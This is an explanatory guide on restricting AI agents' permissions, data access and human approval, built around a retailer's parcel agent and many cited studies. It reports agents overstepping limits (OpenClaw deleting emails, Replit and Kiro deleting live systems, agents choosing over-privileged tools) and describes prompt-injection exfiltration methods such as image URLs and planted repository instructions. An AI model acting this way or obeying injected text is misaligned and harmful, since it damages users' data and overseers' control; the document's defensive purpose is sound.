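
ScopeGate also refused all 48 disguised or malformed requests in a fixed test, and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal. But an earlier version had a serious bug. In most programming languages, a special value called NaN ("not a number") is neither larger nor smaller than anything, so a rule that refuses amounts above $50 lets it through. The corrected rule accepts only ordinary numbers between zero and the limit. Because a gateway can have bugs like any other software, the retailer should try to break it before trusting it.

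Larger tests also support enforcing limits outside the model. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent or its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% for agents with instructions alone and 0.2% for agents behind a gateway that enforced the rules outside the model. The researchers work for Redpanda, which uses a version of this gateway in production. The rules in their simulations were known, and a real organisation will probably do worse, mostly because its rules will have gaps. But the difference is so large that much of the benefit would likely remain.

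A gateway also can't control what doesn't pass through it. In four of those trials, the agent never received a protected value but worked it out from other information and included it in its answer. *NOMOS* likewise doesn't cover what an agent may say. The parcel agent could promise a customer $500 in writing, and the gateway would refuse the credit only after the customer had read the promise. The retailer could reduce this risk by sending the credit message from a fixed template once the payment has gone through.

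It also matters who can change the rules. In the design that Millstone and colleagues tested, the data owner sets the maximum permission and the agent's developers can only reduce it. At the retailer, the finance team could set the $50 cap, and a developer who wanted to raise it to $100 would have to ask them.

### Limits close to the equipment

A gateway offers little protection if the agent can reach the payment service another way. The retailer can reduce this risk by also enforcing the most important limits in the payment service, so that the service rejects any credit above $50 made with the agent's credential. The cap then holds even if someone misconfigures the gateway.

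Scope limits are more urgent when an agent controls physical equipment, because nobody can restore a broken detector from a backup. The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, uses agents to help run experiments. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on that experience in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. They recommend treating an agent as a fallible operator and setting limits on movement, speed, exposure and command rate in the equipment's firmware (its built-in software) or in the control system. Checks in the agent's own tools are the fallback, because a script that sends commands directly would bypass them.

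They also recommend a dedicated gateway between the agent and the control system. It lets the agent read a named set of values and change only those its current task requires. A developer can't remove the restriction by editing the agent's code.

Locks address a different danger, which is two legitimate users moving the same instrument at once. Only the lock's holder can operate the instrument. The lock records who holds it and expires safely if the holder's program crashes, and a human operator can revoke it at any time. Without this override, an agent that misreads the situation might keep control while a person tries to prevent damage.

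Some of the facility's instruments already have a simpler version. A program called the Queue Server has one slot for operations that move equipment. During a scan the slot is full, so the server rejects an agent's request to move a motor, though the agent can still read the motor's position. Du and colleagues describe two gaps in this protection. The server doesn't detect commands that reach the equipment by another route, such as an operator moving the motor by hand. The connector that links agents to the server also doesn't require human approval, because its designers left that to the software running the agent. If a team chooses software without an approval step, the equipment moves without review. Anyone who assembles an agent from separate parts should therefore check which part supplies each control.

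### Can a narrow trial still be informative?

Testing such a restricted agent sometimes doesn't show how it would behave in production. Yue had first tested OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. According to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), Yue later called the episode a "rookie mistake". The small inbox limited the possible damage, but it never filled the model's memory, which is what caused the later failure.

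Yue could instead have given the agent access to the whole inbox through a credential that didn't allow deletion. The agent would have worked on the real task and might well have lost the instruction in the same way. If so, it would have tried and failed to delete hundreds of emails, and a log of those attempts would have been strong evidence against giving it more access.

It helps to separate limits that reduce the consequences of a mistake from limits that change the task. A ceiling on total credits, an expiring credential and a block on deletion mostly reduce the consequences. Giving the agent only short conversations, easy questions or customers who write in fluent English changes the task. A volume limit can do either. If the retailer picks 1,000 messages a month at random, the agent gets the same mix as in production. If staff pick them, they will probably keep the difficult ones for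 themselves, and the results will look better than they would in production.

Even the $50 cap changes the task slightly, because an agent that knows about it may ask for exactly $50 whenever it is unsure. For a random sample of messages, the retailer could leave the cap out of the agent's instructions, still enforce it in the gateway, and record the amounts the agent requests. This would show what the agent might do with a higher limit, without the retailer paying more than the cap allows.

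An agent that receives an error after a refusal may give up or try something else. In the trials by Millstone and colleagues, agents completed 79.1% of tasks without the gateway and 60.9% with it. That is a real loss, but the first figure includes tasks that agents completed by breaking the rules. When the researchers counted only useful work done safely, completion was 21.8 percentage points higher with the gateway (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). A team that compares only raw completion rates could wrongly conclude that the limits had made its agent worse.

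Low volume makes rare failures hard to detect, and better design can't remove this problem. If a serious failure happens once in 10,000 actions, there is less than a 10% chance of seeing it in a month of 1,000 actions. The retailer can partly make up for this by running the agent on thousands of old messages in a sandbox, where its mistakes affect nobody.

Some limits that change the task are still worth keeping. The retailer should keep injury reports away from the agent because it can't cap the harm from a bad answer to someone whose heater has caught fire, as it can cap the size of a credit. It should also record that the pilot produced no evidence about how the agent handles injury reports, so that nobody later cites a good record on late parcels as a reason to let the agent handle them.

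## How is its access to data limited?

The retailer can reverse a mistaken credit, but it can't take back a customer's address once a stranger has seen it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an agent may change nothing when it reads a sensitive record, but a disclosure can't always be undone. The retailer therefore has to decide in advance what data the agent can read and where it can send that data.

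### Five levels of exposure

An organisation can start an AI system on invented data and move towards live records as it learns more.

| Level | What the parcel agent works with | What this protects | What a test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Invented customers and orders | Real customers, unless the invented records copy real ones too closely | Oddities nobody thought to invent, such as two orders with one tracking number |
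| Masked data | Real orders with the names, addresses and phone numbers replaced | Customers' identities, in part | Errors that depend on the hidden details, such as a misread flat number |
| Read-only copy | Last night's copy of the order database | The live records, from changes and deletions | Anything that has changed since last night, and mistakes in writing |
| Live records, filtered by the user's own rights | The signed-in customer's current orders | Every other customer | Patterns across customers, such as one person claiming credits from several accounts |
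| Write access | The same orders, and the ability to post a credit | Nothing by itself, so the caps on credits matter most here | Mainly failures too rare to appear in a short pilot |

Masking protects people less than it seems to. If only one person in a village orders a cello, removing the buyer's name doesn't hide who it was. Customers also mention illnesses and phone numbers in their messages, and software that only blanks out the name column will miss these. Masking can also hide a problem the retailer is looking for. If the retailer replaces every name, it can't tell whether the agent refuses customers with foreign names more often.

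The order of the levels is only a rough guide to risk. A read-only copy of the whole database exposes far more people than live access to one customer's orders. Replit's read-only copy stops its coding agent from deleting live records but not from leaking them. Combining levels is often better, for example by masking the copy and including only the orders the test needs.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) separates read and write permissions because reading mainly risks leaks, while writing lets an attacker make lasting changes or impersonate someone. In an example from *ASTELD* (2026), an attacker who gets the assistant OpenClaw to edit its own memory files can make the malicious behaviour survive a restart.

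*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which studies agents in healthcare, notes that direct database access can make an agent's answers more accurate but gives attackers a new way in. It recommends treating agents as a new kind of user, with the same access controls and logging as people. That is a good minimum, but agents probably need tighter limits. A clerk allowed to open any order might open 60 in a day, while an agent with the same permission could open all of them.

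### Whose permissions does the agent use?

An agent can borrow its user's permissions or have its own. Borrowing is easier to set up, but it often gives the agent much more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository (a project's store of code). The task needs two read-only tools. If the user connects the assistant with an older type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach.

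In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped the agent from fixing the code in the user's next task.

Excess access is common outside AI too. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but agents inherit permissions from these systems. Most employees never use their spare permissions, but an agent might if a stranger sends it a message telling it to.

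Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner, a stated purpose and roles limited to particular tasks. It warns against granting broad administrator roles to start a pilot and leaving them in place after the pilot works. A separate identity also helps with monitoring and shutdown. If the agent shares a clerk's account, the retailer can't tell which of them opened a record, and it can't lock out the agent without locking out the clerk.

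However, an agent with its own identity may be able to do things for its users that they couldn't do themselves. The parcel agent serves every customer, so its permissions might cover every order. If a customer asks about a neighbour's order, the database receives a request that looks valid because it comes from an authorised agent. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, explain it by distinguishing authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that request is allowed.

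The retailer can solve this by checking the agent's permissions and the customer's together:

1. The customer signs in, and the website confirms who it is.
2. A credential service outside the agent issues a token that names the agent, the customer and the task. The token works only with the order database and expires after ten minutes.
3. The gateway that checks the agent's tool calls attaches the token to the order lookup. The model never sees it.
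4. The order database checks the token and returns only that customer's orders.

OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials of this kind, kept outside the text the model works from. An attacker can't trick the model into repeating credentials that never appear in that text. Stopping an agent in an emergency doesn't necessarily cancel the credentials it has already received, but here they would expire within ten minutes.

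Separate identities don't help much if the identity system is poorly configured. In Microsoft's system, several agents can share a parent "blueprint" that holds their sign-in credentials, and Compass Security points out that someone who steals those credentials may compromise all of the agents. Microsoft warns that the system allows every agent's request for a token unless the organisation adds a policy that blocks unapproved agents.

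There is no finished official guide yet. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for views on agent identity in a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence), still invites comments. Organisations already seem to agree on the basics, though. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) lists agent identity, scoped credentials and least privilege among the most repeated requests in filings to a related NIST inquiry.

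### Search indexes and outgoing links

Many AI systems find information through a search index, which holds copies of passages from an organisation's documents. Searching these copies can bypass the access rules on the originals. Suppose the retailer indexes its shared drive so that staff can ask an assistant about company policy. The drive includes a folder of complaints about employees that only the personnel team can open. If the index copies the text without the folder's permissions, any member of staff can use the assistant to find out which colleagues have had complaints made against them.

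The search index should store each document's access rules with every passage, and the search should discard passages the user can't open before passing the rest to the model. The index also needs to update quickly when the rules change. Otherwise, an employee who left the personnel team on Monday may still be able to search its files on Friday.

Even a correct filter can expose sensitive information, because facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. An employee might have permission to see each team's size and total pay, which together reveal a person's salary if the team has only one member. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. A partial solution is to keep the most sensitive collections out of the index during a pilot.

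Limits on where data can go have to cover images and links as well as email and file uploads. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that a tool can leak data by loading an image or by giving the user a link to click. For example, an attacker's instruction might tell an assistant to include an image in its answer and put a customer's address in the image's URL. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the customer's address to the attacker's server. Because the browser makes this request, blocking the assistant's network access wouldn't stop the leak. The page that displays the answer also has to block outside images and unapproved links.

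### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named three features of AI agents that are especially dangerous in combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can place text in front of it can tell it to find the private data and send it to them. This attack can't work if any one of the three is missing.

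An email assistant often has all three. The inbox alone supplies two, because it holds private messages and anyone who knows the address can add text to it. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password reset emails and then delete them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, such as human approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes of state, such as deleting files or making payments, which can do harm without sending data out.

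Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, and a spam email that tells it to collect the inbox's contents and send them to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack, but each choice has a cost:

- **No untrusted text.** The assistant reads only emails from trusted senders, so it never sees the spam. It also never sees a first email from a new client, and a friend's hacked account could still get an attack through.
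- **No private data.** The assistant works in a test environment with an inbox that contains nothing sensitive. It may obey the spam, but it has nothing worth sending. This suits an early trial, though the owner still has to read the real email.
- **No free way out.** The assistant reads everything but can send messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The attack fails at the last step, unless the person approves the draft without reading it.

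The last option is probably the most useful for a real assistant, because the assistant can still read and summarise the whole inbox. It works best when most messages go to recipients on the trusted list, so the owner has few drafts to check.

The rule is less useful for judging agents that have all three properties in a limited form. The parcel agent reads strangers' messages, looks up private orders, and can send replies and grant credits, so it breaks the rule. But it can look up only the signed-in customer's orders and reply only to that customer. An attacker who takes control of it through a message learns only what they could already see and can gain at most a capped credit.

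A customer's order may also contain text from someone else, which is harder to handle. Suppose an outside seller writes a delivery note telling the agent to send customers to a fake payment page. The agent leaks no data, but a customer may enter a card number on that page. Meta says its rule does not cover lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in an agent's reply, or ordinary mistakes. OpenClaw's deletion of Summer Yue's emails was such a mistake, with no attacker involved.

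An agent can also acquire the three properties one after another. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet first and then open internal systems, if it permanently loses its outside connection when it switches. Parkinson and colleagues propose a stricter version in which a property, once acquired, counts until the session ends and the agent's working memory is wiped. This makes sense for private data and untrusted text, because what the agent read may still be in its memory. It usually seems excessive for the outside connection, because an agent can't leak a secret it hasn't yet read. The exception is an agent that used the connection to set up something lasting, such as a rule that forwards all future email.

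Splitting the work between several agents doesn't necessarily help. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team in which one agent reads untrusted email, another reads private records, and both pass text to a third that can make payments. The team breaks the Rule of Two even though each agent may satisfy it alone. The paper's check follows text from agent to agent and flags any agent that can make changes and can receive both untrusted text and private data.

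*L3M* (2026) describes a way for an agent to sort bug reports without reading them. A separate program gives each report to a second model, which has no access to project files or the network, and asks it one question. The program passes on only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". An attacker can still take over the second model, but can then change only which of the three words the agent receives. This is very effective protection for sorting messages, but much less useful for answering them, because a one-word answer leaves out most of what a customer wrote.

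These limits would matter less if models had learned to ignore injected instructions, and some recent evidence suggests that they are getting close. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) discusses a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent's auto mode, in which software decides on permission requests in place of the user. The testers made 720 attempts across 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none succeeded against the three Claude models they tested. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack that might still work, in which a malicious software package disguises a data-stealing step as a normal part of running its tests.

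The result is impressive, but zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. These attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so the success rate for new kinds of attack is even less certain. Attackers can also try thousands of times and keep whatever works. Willison still prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. This seems especially right for a partly governed system, because its owner usually hasn't tested how well the model resists attacks.

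### Setting permissions for each task

Most organisations set an agent's permissions by role. A finance agent, for example, gets every permission a finance agent might need, and keeps them all during tasks that need almost none of them. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tested a system that sets permissions separately for each task.

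The test used 600 synthetic tasks for an invented software company with six departments. A language model wrote the tasks, then in a separate step labelled each one with the permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading the database or sending external email. Before an agent starts a task, the system applies three checks. A role limit removes permissions the department may never use. A small classifier model reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Fixed rules then remove dangerous combinations, such as database access together with web requests, except in departments whose work requires them. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested the system on the other 100.

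The main measure is weighted exposure. Each permission counts for three points, two or one according to its risk, and all 15 together come to 31. If a task needs only to read an uploaded file, which is worth one point, a perfect system would remove the other 30. The results were:

| What sets the permissions | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limit alone | 27.9% | 2% |
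| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limit and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role limit, classifier and forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier greatly reduced exposure, but about 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a needed permission and an average precision across permissions (the share of grants that were correct) of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. With 100 test cases, the 95% interval around 21% is roughly 14% to 30%, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure to meet the 10% limit.

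The 84.4% is the share of permissions the system withheld, weighted by three rough grades of risk. It does not measure how much the system reduced the chance of an attack or the damage one would cause. Permission to read ten records would count the same as permission to read ten million. Removing useful permissions also raises the score, so a system that removed everything would score 100% and complete no tasks.

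Noyan's other figures imply that a perfect system would have scored no more than about 86%. After the classifier ran, the average task kept 4.89 points of permissions, of which 0.53 were unnecessary, so tasks needed at least 4.36 of the 31 points on average. The classifier was close to the best possible score, and its remaining weakness was mostly that it broke some tasks.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model given six examples in its instructions, removed a needed permission from 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small classifier at the same settings. But it gave an unnecessary permission to 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the classifier. Noyan also replaced the small classifier's decisions about external email with a fixed list of rules, which reduced the share of tasks missing a needed permission from 21% to 18%.

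The rules against forbidden combinations had no effect in the main test because the classifier never granted one. They matter more if an attacker bypasses the classifier, for instance by planting text in the task description. Without the classifier, the rules reduced three departments' weighted permissions by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost all of the blocked tasks needed only one half of a forbidden pair. Blocking an agent only when it tries to use both halves should avoid this problem, but Noyan hasn't tested this. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results can't show how often a real attack would succeed.

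### Predicting what users want, and labelling powerful tools

Per-task permissions depend on what a task needs, which may differ from what the user is willing to share. An AI travel agent might need a passport number to book a flight, but the traveller might prefer to type it in themselves. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an imaginary assistant could share in various situations. They then built a system that predicts each person's choices from their earlier answers and those of similar people.

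The predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system predicted only the cases it was most confident about, and fell to 66.9% when it had no history for the user. Adding the user's decisions from one to four earlier requests improved the 66.9% figure by 10.8%. This suggests that an assistant should ask a new user about most sensitive data, and decide for itself only once it has some answers to learn from.

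Even at 94.4% accuracy, about one decision in 18 is wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the data, because sharing someone's favourite cuisine by mistake is much less serious than sharing a diagnosis. Wu and colleagues also found that participants often allowed too much or too little, so a system that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes. It seems better to set a firm limit without relying on predictions, and use them only to reduce the number of questions within it.

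Another approach is to tell the agent how powerful its tools are and hope that it picks a less powerful one. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), using eight models and 544 simulated tasks. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager, and could either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database, bypassing the usual checks. Each task had three standard tools and three needlessly powerful ones. Any of the six could finish the job, but each standard tool failed the first time the agent tried it.

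The researchers labeled each tool with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. On the model that improved most, Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks in which the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels about response times didn't reduce this share on any model, so the improvement wasn't just due to the extra text; the information about privilege mattered.

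Often, though, the agent only used the powerful tool later. On the same model, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege and retry failed tools raised it to 51.1%, but the agent still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks. Labels and instructions are easy to add and worth having, but Parkinson and colleagues conclude that they can't replace enforcement.

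The experiment also suggests that taking away permissions could lead an agent to use more powerful tools. Without simulated failures, two smaller models used a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of tasks. When failures were simulated and the models had no labels or instruction, they used a powerful tool too early in more than half of tasks. An agent that loses a permission it needs also gets an error, and may respond in the same way. Organisations should therefore remove access to powerful tools at the same time as they narrow access to ordinary ones.

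### Is the extra security worth the failed tasks?

Whether restricting an agent's access is worthwhile depends mainly on how much damage the agent could do without the restriction. The parcel agent has three tools and needs most of them for most messages. Its expected harm is already at most $100 a month, so a classifier that made a fifth of the agent's tasks fail would cost the retailer more than it could save.

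Restricting access could be worth the cost for a general office assistant that can read the whole customer database. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 tasks a month, the restriction removes a permission needed for 230 of them, and each of those takes $5 of staff time to fix. That costs $13,800 a year. If a leak of the database would cost $2 million, the restriction breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by about 0.7 percentage points. A reduction that large seems plausible for an agent that reads outside email, but nobody has measured it.

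Some restrictions disrupt legitimate tasks much less. In Noyan's test, the role limit removed more than a quarter of the weighted exposure and took a needed permission from only 2% of tasks. Filtering records by the user's own rights should break few legitimate tasks, because the user had no right to the other records. An organisation should usually start with these restrictions, and with limits on where the data can go, before it tries to predict what each task needs.

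The office assistant's owner can test per-task permissions without interrupting the assistant's work. Noyan describes an observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps the permissions of its role while the system records each tool call it would have blocked. The owner could run this mode for a month and count how many of those calls were legitimate. If the count is high, the owner could enforce per-task limits only on the most dangerous permissions, such as reading the database, and keep observing the rest. The assistant remains fully exposed during that month, so the owner should first remove its unrestricted ability to send data out, for example by letting it message only colleagues.

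## Which actions should wait for human approval?

It makes sense for the retailer to require human approval only for the parcel agent's actions where a mistake would be serious, and to use cheaper kinds of review for the rest. Having a person approve all 1,000 actions a month would cost $2,000 at $2 a review, and would prevent only part of an expected harm that is already no more than $100.

### Four ways to involve a person

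*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes approval before an action, review after it, and escalation when the software detects a sign of risk. A person can also approve a whole plan. To compare these four options, suppose a flood at a warehouse delays 60 parcels, and the retailer wants the agent to give each customer a $25 credit.

With separate approval, a person would decide on the 60 credits one at a time. Each order would get some attention, but the reviews would cost $120, and the reviewer would see separate, harmless-looking $25 requests instead of a $1,500 expense.

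Under plan approval, the agent lists the 60 orders and amounts, and a person checks the list once. This takes less of the reviewer's time and makes the total obvious. The reviewer may also notice that five of the orders came from a different warehouse. The main danger is that the agent departs from the plan, so the gateway should store the approved list and refuse any credit that isn't on it. The gateway couldn't enforce a plan that said only "compensate the affected customers".

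With review after the event, the agent grants the credits and a person reads through them that evening. This works fairly well for credits, because the retailer can cancel one that a customer hasn't spent, but badly for emails, which nobody can unsend. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version in which a person inspects the agent's work before it becomes final. A folder of draft emails is a simple example.

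With escalation, the agent works alone until a warning sign appears. Zhou and colleagues list sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as examples. Podala Narasimha recommends handing the problem to a person after the agent repeatedly fails to fix the same thing, after the gateway repeatedly blocks its requests, or when a change hasn't improved the problem that prompted it. Escalation takes little human time, but it catches only the signs that someone anticipated, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't report low confidence. It also needs someone to escalate to. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government agencies to document their escalation paths and who is accountable for an agent's decisions.

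### What makes an action worth reviewing

Five criteria help to sort actions. The examples below cover work the retailer might give to other agents as well as this one.

| Criterion | Can usually go ahead | Should usually wait |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Adding a label to a customer's message | Deleting the message |
| Effect on outsiders | Writing a note that only staff can see | Sending a complaint to the carrier |
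| Value at stake | Granting a $20 credit | Ordering $50,000 of stock |
| Sensitivity | Checking where a parcel is | Sending a customer's address to another company |
| Novelty | Granting the 500th credit for a late parcel | Granting the first credit for a parcel that the carrier says it delivered |

Official guidance mentions some of these actions more than others. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to individuals (ASD, 2026) emphasises actions that affect third parties or other users. Six cyber security agencies' joint guidance on AI agents recommends approval "where the cost of error is high". Its examples include sending data out of a network, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

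Unfamiliar kinds of action get less attention, but they matter a lot in a partly governed system. The retailer may have a good record of the agent's ordinary credits but none of how it handles disputed deliveries. A sensible policy would send the agent's first 50 decisions on disputed deliveries to a person for approval and then count how many were wrong.

### Comparing a review with its cost

The criteria don't settle how large a loss has to be before a review is worthwhile. A simple rule is to ask for approval when:

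**chance of harm × loss × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of the review**

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions, and each review costs $2. The agent should then ask for approval only if a mistake would cost more than $4,000. For a potential loss of $500, a review is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $500 = $0.25, which is less than it costs, while for a potential loss of $50,000 it is worth $25.

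A small action can still be worth reviewing if it is likely to be wrong. For the customer whose wedding dress arrived a day late, the agent requests a $45 credit, although the rule requires a parcel to be at least three days late. If one in five such requests is a mistake, a review is worth 0.2 × $45 × 0.5 = $4.50, more than twice what it costs.

The cost of review should include the reviewer's wages, the time customers spend waiting, and the acceptable actions that reviewers sometimes refuse. The catch rate also depends on how many requests each reviewer sees, because people who answer hundreds of them tend to stop reading carefully (approval fatigue). If reviewers can't judge a kind of action at all, the catch rate is zero, and asking them isn't justified however large the possible loss. The organisation should then forbid the action or find a reviewer who can judge it.

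Nobody knows the chance of harm for a new system, but the same rule can be used to calculate the break-even chance, above which approval is worthwhile. For a $500 loss it is 0.8%, and about 375 actions in a row without harm would give 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. The parcel agent could reach that number in two weeks. For a $50,000 loss the break-even chance is one in 12,500, and the same confidence would take about 37,500 harmless actions, or just over three years at 1,000 a month. So a pilot can often show that actions with small possible losses don't need approval, but it can rarely show this when the possible loss is very large.

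The rule, like the formula for expected harm, applies to one action at a time. An attacker could split $50,000 into 100 payments of $500, each well below the $4,000 threshold, so the retailer should apply the threshold to the day's total as well.

Some harms don't fit the rule because they can't be measured in money. If an agent gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the retailer might pay a fine or a settlement, but neither amount would measure the harm to the customer. If the retailer put a very large number in the formula instead, the choice of number would decide the answer. It seems better to list a few such actions and either require approval for them whatever the calculation gives or bar the agent from taking them at all. The retailer has already barred its agent from changing addresses.

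### Different rules for different environments

The same action can be harmless on a test system and disastrous on a live one. Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper on agents that manage servers sets approval rules by type of action and environment. The environments include development, where engineers build and experiment, and staging, a rehearsal copy of the live production system.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
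|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

Podala Narasimha recommends giving the agent a way to propose any change it could make directly. For example, instead of changing a server's settings itself, an agent can write out the new settings and submit them for review. The engineers then have a history of changes and can restore the earlier version. Proposals are probably the most useful idea in the scheme, because reviewers can read them when they have time, without keeping an agent waiting.

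Deletion should wait for human approval even in development, where developers often delete test data, because environments aren't always as separate as people think. Replit's agent deleted live records when development and production shared a database, and an approval rule that exempted development would have allowed it to do so.

Letting agents read from production systems without approval is riskier for the retailer than the table suggests. Podala Narasimha's agents can read only from the parts of the system assigned to them, and their tools remove passwords and personal data from logs before the agents see them. An organisation that copies the table without those limits would let an agent read its whole customer database without approval. The paper also reports no measurements of how well the scheme works, so the table is best treated as a starting point.

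### One approval from start to finish

In a well-built approval point, software outside the agent controls the whole process. The retailer could set up its gateway to hold requests that break only the three-day rule, instead of refusing them. The $45 credit for the wedding dress would then go through these steps:

1. **Suspend the action.** The gateway holds the request, and the payment service hears nothing about it yet.
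2. **Show what the agent wants to do.** The reviewer sees who asked, the agent's reason, the exact arguments (this order, this customer, $45) and the predicted effect. The gateway gets the last of these from a dry run, which works out what would change without changing it. Here it would show the customer's balance rising from $0 to $45.
3. **Bind the approval to that action.** The gateway computes a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, from the tool and its arguments. If the agent later changes $45 to $450, the hash no longer matches and the approval doesn't apply. A reviewer who thinks $30 is fairer has to create a new request.
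4. **Let the approval expire.** The retailer might allow 30 minutes and a single use. Otherwise the agent could use the approval next week, after the customer has returned the dress, or use it twice.
5. **Check again and act.** The gateway confirms that the credit still meets the other rules and sends it to the payment service, which applies its own $50 cap. A careless "yes" therefore can't override the firm limits.
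6. **Record the decision.** The log contains the request, what the reviewer saw, who decided, when, and what happened afterwards. It should include refusals, because a reviewer who has never refused anything may not be reading the requests.

If nobody answers an approval request in time, the gateway refuses it and passes the customer's message to a member of staff. Approving unanswered requests would give the agent more freedom when fewer people were watching.

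The reviewer should treat the agent's reason with some suspicion. An agent following an injected instruction can write a convincing one, for example that a manager has already agreed to the credit. The arguments and the predicted effect are more trustworthy if the gateway takes them from the request and the order database, and it should display them more prominently than the agent's reason.

Refusing by default works for credits because paying one a day late does little harm. But in one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an agent wants to restart a failing checkout service, and the gateway waits for the engineer on call to approve that exact restart. If the engineer is asleep, customers can't pay. The retailer could have the gateway call a second engineer after five minutes. It could also let the agent take a few protective steps without approval, such as posting a notice that checkout is unavailable.

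### Who should approve

An approver must know enough to recognise a bad request. An accountant can probably judge a refund but not whether a payment server is safe to restart. The approver must also have the authority to take the action personally. If a clerk may grant credits of up to $100, the gateway should reject the clerk's approval of a $500 credit. Otherwise, the clerk could use the agent to exceed that limit.

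How independent the approver should be depends on whose interests are at stake. When Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, Yue was the best person to approve the deletions, because nobody else knew which emails mattered. But a customer who wants a credit can't approve it, and an employee who asks an agent to delete security records shouldn't be the only one to confirm the request. Asking the requester confirms that the agent has understood the task, but only someone else can check whether the task was a good idea.

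A second approver adds less than the first. If each independently catches half of the harmful actions, the second raises the share caught from 50% to 75%. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and each review costs $2, the second review is worth its cost only when the harm would cause a loss of more than $8,000. In practice the threshold should be higher, because two colleagues often miss the same things and each may assume that the other has checked.

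### The Kiro outage at Amazon

A disputed incident at Amazon shows why it matters who approves an action. Kiro is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, had an interruption in one region in mainland China.

The Financial Times reported the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, these sources said that engineers had let Kiro make some changes, that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

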